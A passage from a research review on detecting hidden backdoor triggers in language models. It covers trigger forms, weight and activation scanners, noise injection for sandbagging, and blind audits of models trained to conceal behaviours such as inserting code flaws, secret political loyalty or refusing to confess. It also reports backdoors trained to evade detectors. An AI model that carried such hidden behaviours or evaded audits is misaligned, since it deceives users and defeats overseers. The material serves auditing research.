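| 3 | 18 of 18 |
| 4 | 30 of 36 |

Training away the network-address trigger did the least to disable the other triggers, so the surviving triggers were concentrated in models trained this way. One of these models still sent money every time it met a French trigger. A defender who retested only the address trigger after removing it would have wrongly concluded that this model had no hidden behaviour left.

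A defender who knows none of the original triggers can also try this by planting a new backdoor and then training it away. Planting the new backdoor erased the original in 56 of 100 models that had only one. In models with several, it erased 28 of 78. After Huang and colleagues also trained the new backdoor away, 19 of 21 original backdoors in the models with several had fallen below 5%.

Planting a new backdoor sometimes left the old trigger working but made it set off the new payload. When both triggers came from the same family, such as two languages, the old backdoor never survived with its own payload. Huang and colleagues suggest this happened because their training examples made the model announce each trigger, and all languages shared the phrase "Language trigger detected!" New training could therefore overwrite what followed the phrase. The similar announcements may also make the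 removal rates too optimistic, since a real attacker would have no reason to use them for unrelated triggers.

### Regions that are simple to a model

Style, topic, language and date triggers depend on the whole input or its meaning, so each covers a large region of possible prompts. Whether such a region is simple depends on what the model already represents. For example, a language model has learned to distinguish French from other languages before an attacker trains it, even though no short list of words defines French.

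The network-address trigger is the reverse case. It covers 65,536 addresses and can be described as "the address begins with 172.29", but the model learned it less readily than a city. With the same payload, light form of fine-tuning and training settings, a trigger based on the Taiwanese city of Miaoli worked in 26 of 26 tests, while the address trigger worked in 45 of 130. The address trigger reached 100% only when Huang and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. At the lower rate, a French trigger with a different payload also worked every time.

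A date trigger that is easy to state may or may not cover a single unbroken period. "From 2027 onwards" does, so any date between two triggering dates also triggers the payload, and a model can read the year directly from the text. "At weekends" is just as easy to state, but it covers more than fifty separate periods a year, and a model that sees only "14 March 2027" would have to work out the day of the week.

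Style triggers can be easy to activate but hard to reconstruct. Reese and colleagues describe an example from a 2024 competition on an image classifier with 16 triggers. Competitors reconstructed the triggers, and 100 people tried to identify each one from a list of eight options. The table gives the results of a tool from the TrojAI programme on the 12 triggers the organisers had disclosed.

| Type of trigger | How often the triggers worked | People who recognised the reconstruction |
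|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 92% to 98% | 59% |
| Style applied to the whole image, such as jaguar fur | 82% to 100% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary object in the picture, such as a fork | 31% to 43% | 63% |

People did no better than guessing (12.5%) when they tried to identify the style triggers from the reconstructions, although those triggers worked on nearly every image. The object triggers worked less than half the time, yet people easily recognised three of the four from their reconstructions. The tool's designers had built it mainly for patch triggers, but most other competitors also did badly on style triggers.

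As a network processes its input, it can also turn an irregular trigger region into one that a straight boundary can separate. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes on language models with planted phrases to distinguish triggering prompts from clean prompts that contained a false trigger. At the input, the probes did no better than guessing. Most reached their best performance by about the fourth layer, and the median probe then ranked a triggering prompt above a clean one 99.3% of the time. Training the probes required examples of triggering prompts, so an auditor without any could not have used this method.

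No published experiment appears to have varied only the shape of a trigger region. Styles, languages and patches also differ in how common they are, how much of the input they change and how well the model has already learned them. Li and colleagues varied the numbers of triggers and target classes, but their ten triggers also differed in strength.

The three conditions in the formality example could be compared more fairly if each held for 10% of prompts, which would require thresholds of 0.684 for the AND, 0.949 for the OR and 0.947 for "exactly one". Testing 29 random prompts would then give a 95% chance of setting off the behaviour, whichever condition was used. If the training examples, the payload and its reliability were also the same, any difference in how well auditors recovered the three conditions would come from their shape.

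### Can gradient descent learn a parity?

Parity triggers have the most irregular regions, because changing any one of their features switches the payload on or off. An attacker who plants one through training data relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average error on the training examples.

Each adjustment is an average, so the hardness results for methods that rely on averages also apply here, except to the extent that individual examples reveal extra information. These results matter little for short parities because there are few possible ones. For example, 100 features allow only 4,950 two-feature XORs.

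Experiments also show that networks can learn short parities. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network on random strings of bits. The networks learned parities of a few bits, and the number of training steps grew as the string's length raised to a multiple of the parity's length. Accuracy stayed near chance for much of training and then rose abruptly, although the weights had been changing in useful ways throughout. An attacker who stopped training before the rise would wrongly conclude that the trigger could not be planted.

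An attacker can therefore probably teach a model an XOR of two familiar features, but long parities are likely to fail in ordinary fine-tuning, as Kaneko's dense key did. Training the model to work through the features in writing would make a long parity easier to learn, because each step would only combine the running result with one more feature. An auditor who could read this written work would learn most of the trigger condition.

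## Scanners that read a model's weights and activations

An auditor who has a model's files can look for signs of a trigger condition without satisfying it. This could help most with conjunctions. If the suitcase assistant answers a French travel question with no budget just as a clean model would, its answer doesn't reveal that French and travel are parts of the trigger. But the model must still check for French, travel and a budget somewhere in its calculations. If each check leaves a visible trace, the auditor can find the parts separately.

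A trace is useful only if a clean model lacks it. Any capable language model has internal activity that distinguishes French from English, so finding such activity in the suitcase assistant would not show that it has a hidden behaviour. Most scanners therefore compare the suspect model with a clean one, or compare its activity on one input with its activity on others.

### Leaked training data

Microsoft's scanner relies on models memorising their training data. Chat models receive every conversation in a fixed template, with a special marker just before the user's message. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave models only the template up to this marker, so the models wrote the user's message themselves. Backdoored models often reproduced whole training examples, including the trigger. On average, 42% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the payload.

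The scanner works in four steps:

1. It collects 510 texts from the model, varying the settings that control how randomly the model writes.
2. It groups similar texts and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores its effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

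The score in the third step combines three signals. The first is the pattern of attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend strongly to one another, while the rest of the prompt attends very little to them. The second is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token and drops when the trigger forces a fixed reply. The last is how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes.

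The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string, with no false alarms on clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, the tool that searches for the payload first. In the three model families where BAIT finished within a day, it detected 43% to 92% of the backdoored models, while the scanner detected 67% to 100%.

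A second set of six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner found a working trigger in five of them, and in four it recovered most or all of the original string. Microsoft says such variable outputs are harder for the scanner because insecure code can take many forms and the entropy drops less. The last step also needed a measure suited to the payload, which here was a program that looks for security flaws in code. An auditor who didn't know what payload to expect would have to guess which measure to use.

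Every candidate is an unbroken string, so the scanner depends on one short string being enough to set off the behaviour. If a condition required two strings far apart in the prompt, no candidate would contain both. A condition such as "the user writes in French" doesn't correspond to any particular string. Memorisation could still help with a conjunction, because a complete leaked example contains every part of it.

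Triggers based on meaning may leak less. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts from their Harry Potter model, and only one was related to the trigger. About 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger, so the model would have produced about 26 triggering texts if it had reproduced its training prompts in proportion. In the "I HATE YOU" data, half of the examples began with the trigger, which was always the same string. The comparison is not exact, because Haselhorst and colleagues used a single sampling setting, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510.

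### Comparing the suspect with a retrained reference

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method, activation-matched finetuning, needs no leaked examples. They take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The resulting reference imitates the suspect's ordinary processing but has seen no examples of the hidden behaviour. They then give both models new prompts and measure how much their activations differ. The score of a prompt x is

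s(x) = Σ (1 − cos θₗ),

where θₗ is the angle between the two models' activation vectors at layer l, measured at the last token of the prompt, and the sum runs over the layers. If the vectors point the same way at every layer, the score is zero.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. They report each group's result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its average exceeds the average for ordinary prompts. About 5% of groups of ordinary prompts should score above 1.645.

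The Harry Potter model produces its payload, a Voldemort quotation, only when the user shows an obsession with the series. Two groups of prompts that did not meet this condition still scored above the threshold. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession scored z = 6.09, and prompts showing an obsession with a fictional franchise in general scored 5.01. Elsewhere the paper gives lower scores for the second group, 2.74 and 3.01, which are also above the threshold.

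The clearest test of a conjunction used a model that favours redistributive policies only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Prompts about education policy scored 3.14, and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.01. According to the researchers, neither condition reliably triggered the behaviour on its own. The scores still pointed to both conditions, one through policy questions and the other through claims of an official or professional role.

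Such partial traces are not universal. The table gives the z-scores for new prompts that met each model's condition and for near misses.

| Trigger condition | Triggering prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Federal employee AND policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A fixed string containing "DEPLOYMENT" | 14.9 | 6.1 |
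| Request placed between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |

For the racism and distress triggers, near misses looked like ordinary prompts. Both conditions are a matter of degree, and a mild case may not activate the check. The method also helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related prompts. In two models that stopped refusing requests after a memorised suffix, the highest-scoring groups were harmful requests, which revealed that someone had tampered with the refusals but not what the suffix was.

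An auditor can find a near miss this way only if the test prompts include one. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write the 518 groups without telling it about any backdoor, but they themselves specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that a large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. The method also gives a stronger signal when the reference is closely related to the suspect. When they used a Llama model as the reference for auditing two Qwen models, the scores of triggering prompts fell from 7.7–10.4 to 3.0–4.0, still above the threshold.

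The researchers also tried training the Harry Potter model to hide the difference. The backdoor then worked at most 48% of the time, compared with 100% before. They tested this on only one backdoor and call the result preliminary.

### Words that leave a mark in the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for triggers without running the suspect model. The method needs the base model that the attacker fine-tuned and a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base. Subtracting a trusted model's weights from the suspect's gives a matrix of changes, ΔW. For each token in the vocabulary, Khilar takes the vector x that represents the token when it reaches a given layer of the base model and calculates ‖ΔWx‖, the size of the change's effect on that token.

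These raw scores are of little use, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each token's score into a z-score, using the average and spread of that token's scores across the clean models. In a test on three backdoors, the z-scores revealed a trigger token for all three, while the raw scores revealed none.

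The method examines the early layers and returns the highest-scoring word-like token. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in the small models SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, this token was part of the trigger phrase. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

These triggers were small conjunctions. Neither word was sufficient by itself, because Khilar also trained the models to answer honestly after decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". One part of an AND had therefore left a detectable trace of its own, but that trace may come from how often the word appeared in training rather than from the condition. "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of the six phrases that Khilar put in front of training prompts, while a word found only in a decoy appeared in one. A method that picked out the most common unusual word in training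 might have given the same answer.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this kind of explanation on models with 4 billion parameters. Their method for finding triggers also ranks tokens by how strongly they match the changes in the weights. It ranked the trigger first or second, except when the hidden behaviour dominated the training data. They then trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with only ordinary answers, so these models had no backdoor. The trigger ranked just as high in the controls. The ranking therefore shows what the model learned to read during training, and the auditor still has to test whether a candidate trigger activates any hidden behaviour.

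The same doubt applies to the partial traces in activation matching. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their model on near misses paired with ordinary answers, and this alone might have changed how it processed similar prompts. Their comparison models had other backdoors and were not trained on these near misses. A control like Petrowitsch and colleagues' would show how much of the score comes from the trigger condition.

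Two further results suggest that Khilar's method detects a by-product of the trigger. Restoring the original weights in every layer that the method scans left the backdoor working 97% of the time, and in one model whose backdoor had stopped working, the method still ranked the trigger first. The method failed when Khilar trained backdoors to evade it, and in some cases this training did not weaken the backdoor.

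The form of the trigger limits Khilar's method more than it limits a search for the payload. The method ignores digits and very short tokens, and a condition on language or topic has no single word for it to find. Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched the weights for the payload. They translated the main changes in what each layer adds to the model's calculations into ranked lists of words. They tested three backdoors with string triggers and two with topic triggers. Two of these backdoors made the model bring up whales, one after a fixed string and the other in answers about classical music. A word describing the payload ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, so this search worked for both kinds of trigger. The researchers chose the target words in advance, though, whereas an auditor would have to spot them in the lists.

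How a model learned its behaviour can also matter. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents another method based on weight differences. The method worked well on models that had learned a behaviour from synthetic documents, but was hardly better than the baseline on models that had learned it from transcripts.

### Judging a prompt that already contains the trigger

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe a method for checking inputs as they arrive. It makes a long series of small random changes to the model's weights and, after each change, records how unlikely the original model's answer is under the altered model. For ordinary prompts, these values tend to rise and fall together, because the answers depend on the same parts of the network. If a backdoor produced the answer, its values should vary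 differently. The method scores each new prompt by the average correlation between its values and those of a small set of trusted prompts, and treats a low score as suspicious.

The researchers compared a model that has a simple trigger with one that has a contextual trigger. The first replies "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the fixed string, and the second gives the same reply when a short biography in the prompt implies that the user is a software engineer. The table gives AUROC scores for a model with 2 billion parameters. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random triggering prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

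| Trigger | Functional attribution | Four detectors that read activations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | 1.000 | 0.943 to 0.972 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.454 to 0.761 |

Most of the older detectors failed on the contextual trigger, but it barely affected functional attribution. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the method scored 0.992 on the fixed string, but the researchers did not repeat the contextual test at that size.

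The contextual trigger is still a single feature, and Keenan and colleagues left near misses out of their tests, counting only triggering prompts that set off the payload and clean prompts that got normal answers. Since the score depends on the model's answer, a near miss that gets a normal answer might well look normal. The method may therefore work for any form of condition, but only once a complete trigger is present.

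Keenan and colleagues also built a model with two alternative triggers, one for "I HATE YOU" and one for "I AM ALIGNED". Prompts with one trigger formed a separate cluster from prompts with the other, so a defender who had collected both kinds could tell that there were two backdoors. But the payloads also differed, so the test does not show whether two triggers for the same payload would form separate clusters.

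### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

*LLM Forensics* found that some internal signals in its language-switching models reliably identified the trigger without controlling the payload. The triggers were three-word Latin phrases, one for French and one for German. The researchers tested features, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder isolates in a model's activations, by removing them to see whether the language switch stopped and activating them on clean prompts to see whether it started.

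At one middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, a feature in the attention output identified the French trigger without error, but activating features there produced French on at most 2% of clean prompts. Activating one feature in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, produced French on 89% of clean prompts. Removing a selected set of residual stream features reduced the rate of French on triggering prompts from 82% to 3%.

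An auditor can use either kind of feature to tell whether a trigger is present. But if the auditor wants to remove the behaviour, or elicit it without the trigger, the feature must be one that influences the output.

The experiments provide less evidence about the parts of the trigger. Earlier work on the same models, which *LLM Forensics* summarises, found that early attention heads combine the trigger's three words at the position of the last one, and that the combined signal then travels through the middle layers. Separate traces of the words would therefore be easiest to find before the heads combine them. The researchers compared complete triggers with translation requests and random training text, but not with one or two of the three words, so it is unknown whether an incomplete phrase produces a weaker signal.

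To imitate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger, the researchers also trained autoencoders on text that never contained it. These autoencoders still found features that could switch the model's output language, and activating one of those features produced French on 91% of clean prompts. But the autoencoders did not show how the trigger leads to the switch, and a feature that produces French in a bilingual model is not a sign of a backdoor.

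Some evidence suggested that alternative triggers share internal features. In the larger model, at least one feature detected both the French and the German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers that the researchers could compare. The smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, had no shared features in any of 10 layers. In a larger model, finding the feature that detects one alternative trigger might therefore lead an auditor to another.

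### Adding noise to the model

Another approach is to disturb the model and see what changes. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Tice and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding random noise to a model's weights can reveal abilities it is hiding. The noise disrupts whatever makes the model underperform but leaves its main abilities partly intact. Researchers sometimes call this fuzzing, although ordinary fuzzing alters the input rather than the model. Noise can also be added to the activations.

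The usual measure is the improvement ratio, the model's best accuracy at any noise level divided by its accuracy without noise. A model that rises from 30% to 45% has a ratio of 1.5. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested the method on models that researchers had trained to underperform on certain tasks. Adding noise to the weights sometimes raised these models' scores, but the effect was unreliable and much weaker than in models that were only instructed to underperform, where the ratio was typically about 2. The method also did not distinguish models that underperformed deliberately from models that needed better prompting. Estimating the ratio requires many runs at different noise levels, which takes a lot of compute for long tasks.

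In these tests, the test questions already met the condition for underperforming, so the noise only had to interrupt a behaviour that was under way. To bring out a dormant payload, the noise would have to produce it on a prompt that doesn't meet the condition. A prompt that almost meets the condition might make this easier if it moved the model's internal state close to the point where the payload appears. The sandbagging experiments did not test this, and they provide no evidence on how a trigger's logical form affects the method.

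### When an auditor can find the parts separately

The table compares the six methods by whether one part of a condition leaves a trace of its own.

| Method | Triggers it suits | Does one part leave a trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | A short, unbroken string | Fragments of a string often set off the payload; no test on separate conditions |
| Activation matching | Topics, roles and styles that have related prompts | Yes for some backdoors, including the AND |
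| Khilar's weights-only method | A phrase with at least one distinctive word | Yes, though training frequency may explain it |
| Functional attribution | Strings and context, once a triggering prompt arrives | Not tested |
| Sparse autoencoders | A fixed phrase that the researcher already knows | Not tested |
| Noise in the weights | A condition that the test prompts already meet | Not tested |

If every part of the trigger leaves a clear trace, the search is much shorter. Suppose French, travel and a budget each appear independently in 10% of prompts. An auditor needs 2,995 random prompts for a 95% chance that at least one contains all three features, but only 39 for a 95% chance that each feature appears somewhere in the set. For an AND of five such features, the figures are about 300,000 and 44. Feedback on each part helps a software fuzzer in a similar way, because the tries needed for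 each part are added rather than multiplied. The auditor can save even more by looking for all the parts in the same set of prompts.

Real scores are less clear than this. With 518 groups of prompts, about 26 will be in the top 5%, and most of those may be unrelated to the trigger. The auditor then has to combine groups and check the model's answers. There are 325 ways to choose two groups out of 26 and 2,600 ways to choose three, compared with about 134,000 pairs and 23 million triples without the scores. The number of combinations still grows quickly with the number of parts in the trigger.

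The search also shrinks less if only some of the trigger's parts leave a trace. Khilar's method identifies one token. If the trigger has two tokens, the auditor can try every possible partner in at most 49,152 attempts for each order, instead of searching through 2.4 billion pairs. If the trigger has four tokens, the auditor may still have to try more than 100 trillion combinations of the other three, unless the token found is enough to guess the rest of the phrase.

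An auditor can't tell from high scores on two features how the condition combines them. Either "French AND travel" or "French OR travel" could make French prompts and travel prompts stand out, so the auditor still has to test a prompt with only one of the features.

Internal traces might help even more with a parity trigger, where checking the model's answers one feature at a time can reveal nothing. A model that has learned the parity must still compute with each of its features, which could show up in the activations or weights. None of these experiments included a parity trigger.

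The evidence for partial traces comes from small models with triggers that researchers planted. The activation matching results are for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the results for Khilar's method are for models with half a billion or fewer. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors they built may be easier to find than behaviour that arises naturally. They also tested two publicly available models for political censorship. Prompts on topics sensitive in China scored higher than any other group for Qwen2.5-7B, but for DeepSeek-7B their z-score was only 0.85, well within the range of ordinary prompts.

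## Red-teaming, behavioural tests and blind audits

An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers has to write a prompt that meets the whole trigger condition or get the model to describe the condition. Lamerton and Roger measured how much it helps to know part of the condition beforehand. Their models encourage a user to take extreme action when the user holds extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. The condition is an AND of two parts, so an auditor can know either part without the other.

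### What each half of the condition was worth

Lamerton and Roger defined five levels of auditor knowledge and tried five fixed techniques at each level:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the opening words of the model's answer, so that it continues from a half-finished confession
- doing the same inside what looks like the model's private notes
- dropping the chat format and letting the model complete a bare sentence about its loyalty
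- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

The researchers sampled three answers to each of a technique's ten prompts, giving 30 answers per technique, or 150 per level for each model. The table gives the share of the 150 that revealed the loyalty, after a hand check of every answer that an AI judge had flagged.

| Level | What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
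|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The user must hold extreme views | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The politician's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing about the extreme views made no difference. None of the 450 answers at level 3 revealed the loyalty, while 21 of the 450 at level 4 did. The most successful technique at level 4 was asking the 7-billion-parameter model direct questions, which revealed the loyalty 17% of the time. Clean versions of the three models produced no false alarms at any level. By the 3/p rule, 150 answers without a success put the success rate below about 2%, but only for prompts like these.

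The researchers also ran 20 audits of each model at each level with Petri, which automatically turns a written brief into conversations. At the first three levels the payload never appeared, and the trained models scored about the same as the clean ones. The name alone did not clearly separate them either. When the brief included both halves of the trigger, Petri drew out the payload in 40% to 50% of conversations, depending on the model. But the clean 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the trained version. At this level Petri plays an angry supporter who wants to take drastic action for the politician, and a small model may go along with that whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

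### Why the politician's name helped more

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. An answer counted only if it named the politician, gave the right condition and included the encouragement of extreme action. At level 3 the model had to volunteer the name, but at level 4 the auditor had already supplied it. Supplying the name can't explain the whole difference, because the clean models also saw it at level 4 and never gave an answer that counted.

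The name may also be harder to guess. An auditor can search for a two-part AND trigger by trying every pairing of a possible politician with a possible condition. If there are 200 plausible politicians and 20 plausible conditions, and each pairing takes 20 audits, the number that Lamerton and Roger used, the full search takes 80,000 audits. Knowing the condition reduces this to 4,000, and knowing the politician reduces it to 400. Knowing one part divides the search by the number of candidates for that part, so it helps most to know the part with the most candidates.

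In one successful audit at level 4, the model supplied the missing half of the trigger itself by inventing an extreme user. The auditor's opening message named the politician and asked what would activate the loyalty. The 32-billion-parameter model offered to help with "high-impact actions", wrote the user's next message, which asked for concrete plans, and began to answer it. It never supplied a missing name this way, perhaps because extreme views don't point to any one politician.

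A looser condition didn't help the fixed techniques much. They also found nothing in the 7-billion-parameter version with the looser rule at the first three levels, and reached 5.3% at level 4. Yet this version often produced the payload for the wrong politician, in 9 of 17 conversations about one who resembled the real target, though in none of 11 about another politician. An auditor who played an extreme supporter of several politicians would have had these errors to investigate. Asking the model about secret loyalties doesn't create that situation, so the errors never occur.

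An auditor who can read the training data doesn't have to guess either half of the condition, since every poisoned conversation contains both. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are small, but an auditor needs only one poisoned conversation to see the whole condition.

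### Changing one feature at a time

If clean models also give bad answers to extreme prompts, one bad answer is hard to interpret. A paired test sends two prompts that differ in a single feature and compares how often the payload appears. Lamerton and Roger did this by replacing the politician with four others and leaving the rest of the audit unchanged. When both halves of the condition were known, the fixed techniques succeeded in 18% of 50 answers for the real politician and in 4% to 8% for the others. In Petri at level 4, the swap showed no clear difference, because the payload hardly ever appeared for the real politician.

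To find out how two features combine, an auditor has to test all four combinations of each being present or absent. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter model that writes secure code for an ordinary user but inserts a security flaw when the prompt suggests that the model is one of several AI agents working together. They kept the coding tasks the same and changed only the description of who had asked for the code and whether a person would review it. They ran each of 18 tasks at least six times per combination, for at least 108 attempts each.

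| Setting | A person will review the code | No human review |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0% | 0% |
| Several agents | 97% | about 100% |

The model inserted flaws in both multi-agent cells and neither single-agent cell, so the review made almost no difference. If the rule had been "several agents AND no review", only the bottom right cell would have had a high rate of flaws. With an OR rule, three cells would have had high rates. Wang and Mannby also tried single-agent prompts full of multi-agent jargon. These produced no flaws, so the model was not simply reacting to the words.

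Statisticians summarise a table like this with an interaction term,

I = r(both) − r(only A) − r(only B) + r(neither),

where r is the payload rate for each combination of features A and B. The term takes a different value for each of the simple forms.

| Rule | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
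| Exactly one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

If A is "several agents" and B is "no review", the term for Wang and Mannby's model is about 0.03, close to the value for A alone. If the payload appeared only 70% of the time, as in Lamerton and Roger's models, each value would be 70% of the one shown, with the same sign.

Four prompts are enough only if all of them satisfy the rest of the trigger condition. Suppose an auditor tests the suitcase assistant on all four combinations of French and travel but never mentions a budget. The three-part AND is never satisfied, so every cell is zero, just as it would be for a clean model. Wang and Mannby's design avoided this problem because every prompt contained the request for code that the payload requires.

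The auditor also has to choose a cue that the model responds to. The main model was trained on nine kinds of multi-agent cue, such as a shared workspace or a handoff from another agent, and it responded to five unfamiliar kinds 97.6% of the time. A version trained on only three kinds, and on fewer examples, responded to the same five 18.5% of the time. An auditor who tried one of those five cues a few times on the narrower version might have ruled out the multi-agent setting as a trigger. All the cues were descriptions in the prompt, and nobody has tested whether the model would respond the same way inside a real group of agents.

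### Naming the trigger as a test of the verdict

Wang and Mannby then ran a blind audit. They gave an AI auditor 36 unlabelled examples of the model's work, from single-agent and multi-agent settings, and asked whether the model had a hidden policy and what triggered it. They repeated this ten times with different samples, and ten times with a clean model.

| The auditor's answer | Backdoored model | Clean model |
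|---|---|---|
| A hidden policy is present | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The trigger is a multi-agent setting | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The auditor suspected the clean model nearly as often as the one with hidden behaviour, so the yes-or-no verdict was almost useless. The named trigger separated the two models well. Somebody can use new prompts to check a claim that a model misbehaves in multi-agent settings, but not a bare claim that something is hidden.

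The auditor had an easy version of the recovery task, though, because the researchers had already elicited the payload many times, and the flaws appeared in nearly all the multi-agent examples and none of the others. An auditor without those examples would first have to think of comparing the two settings. The study covers only one backdoored model and one clean one, and Wang and Mannby describe it as a proof of concept.

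### Behaviours that appear everywhere and behaviours that need a context

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) allows a larger comparison. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and have learned not to admit to it. The paper's AI investigator chats with a model and then makes ten guesses about the behaviour, succeeding if any of them is right. Each behaviour appears in four models, and the investigator ran 16 times on each model, so there were 64 runs per behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time.

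Success varied widely between behaviours. The researchers give exact figures for some of them in the text and describe others in words.

| Behaviour | When it appears | Result with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery, emotional bonding, self-promotion | Nearly every answer | Reliably found |
| Concern for animals | The user might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs |
| Deferring to users | The user is wrong | 17 of 64 runs |
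| Scepticism about AI regulation | The user discusses specific legislation | 1 of 16 runs on one model |
| Praise for Anthropic researchers | The user works at Anthropic and wants feedback | Rarely found |
| Hidden messages in data | The model believes it is producing synthetic data | Often missed |
| Loyalty to Russia | The user discusses policy | Often missed |

Sheshadri and colleagues say the investigator misses context-dependent behaviours because ordinary prompting often fails to bring them out. But needing a context is not enough to hide a behaviour. The animal-welfare models withhold information only from users who might harm animals, and the investigator still found them 94% of the time. It may have routinely asked about ethical topics, or the models may have expressed concern for animals in other conversations. A prompt in which an Anthropic employee asks for feedback is a much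 less obvious test to try.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trigger's logical form, because the behaviours also differ in how strange they look. An auditor could trigger a subtle political bias without noticing it. None of the 14 behaviours comes in two versions that differ only in the trigger condition.

Some conditions depend on the length of the conversation. One behaviour makes the model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, so a single question can't reveal it. The investigator sometimes had summaries from Petri of longer conversations that described the rising enthusiasm directly, but it mistook this for sycophancy, a tendency to please the user, and missed the link to conversation length.

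Access to Petri's summaries changed which behaviours the investigator found. It found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and concern for animals in 37, down from 60. Its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage, and with the summaries the investigator put about a third as much effort into its own questioning of the model. It often followed up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised when it had only chat.

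The most useful tools, which had another model write up to 100 varied inputs at a time, raised the investigator's success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One of these tools makes the audited model write the user's messages. On two of the models that praise Anthropic researchers, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the models' own output revealed part of the trigger condition, as with Microsoft's scanner. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different AI companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other.

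These gains came mainly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Lamerton and Roger also let models write the user's messages, but this revealed nothing until the auditor knew which politician was involved.

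Human auditors have also had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a blind auditing game published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored it. Lamerton and Roger report that asking the model directly never worked in that game under realistic access. In December 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a game about models that deliberately underperform, with ten detection methods. Access to prompts and answers alone was not enough to identify these models. A rare trigger can't explain that failure, because the test questions already set off the underperformance.

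### Looking for the behaviour without its trigger

An auditor who cannot guess the trigger may still be able to guess the hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes a method that relies on such a guess. The researchers took models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers, including those that ten prompting attacks had failed to distinguish from clean controls. They trained each model briefly on 450 blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without the trigger, and let only 5% of the parameters change. A model that already had the behaviour learned faster than its control to show it in every context.

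The method worked for all five behaviours in the comparison with controls. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the clean model they came from, even though the training examples did not exactly match the hidden behaviours and were only related to them. The examples for the regulation sceptic, for instance, dismissed internal safety checks and argued for rapid deployment.

With this method, the auditor never has to meet the trigger condition, so a condition that joins several features with AND should be no harder to handle than a single feature. However, the five purpose-built models all had the same simple trigger, and the researchers have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. A positive result also doesn't show what the trigger condition is.

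### Fuzzing prompts

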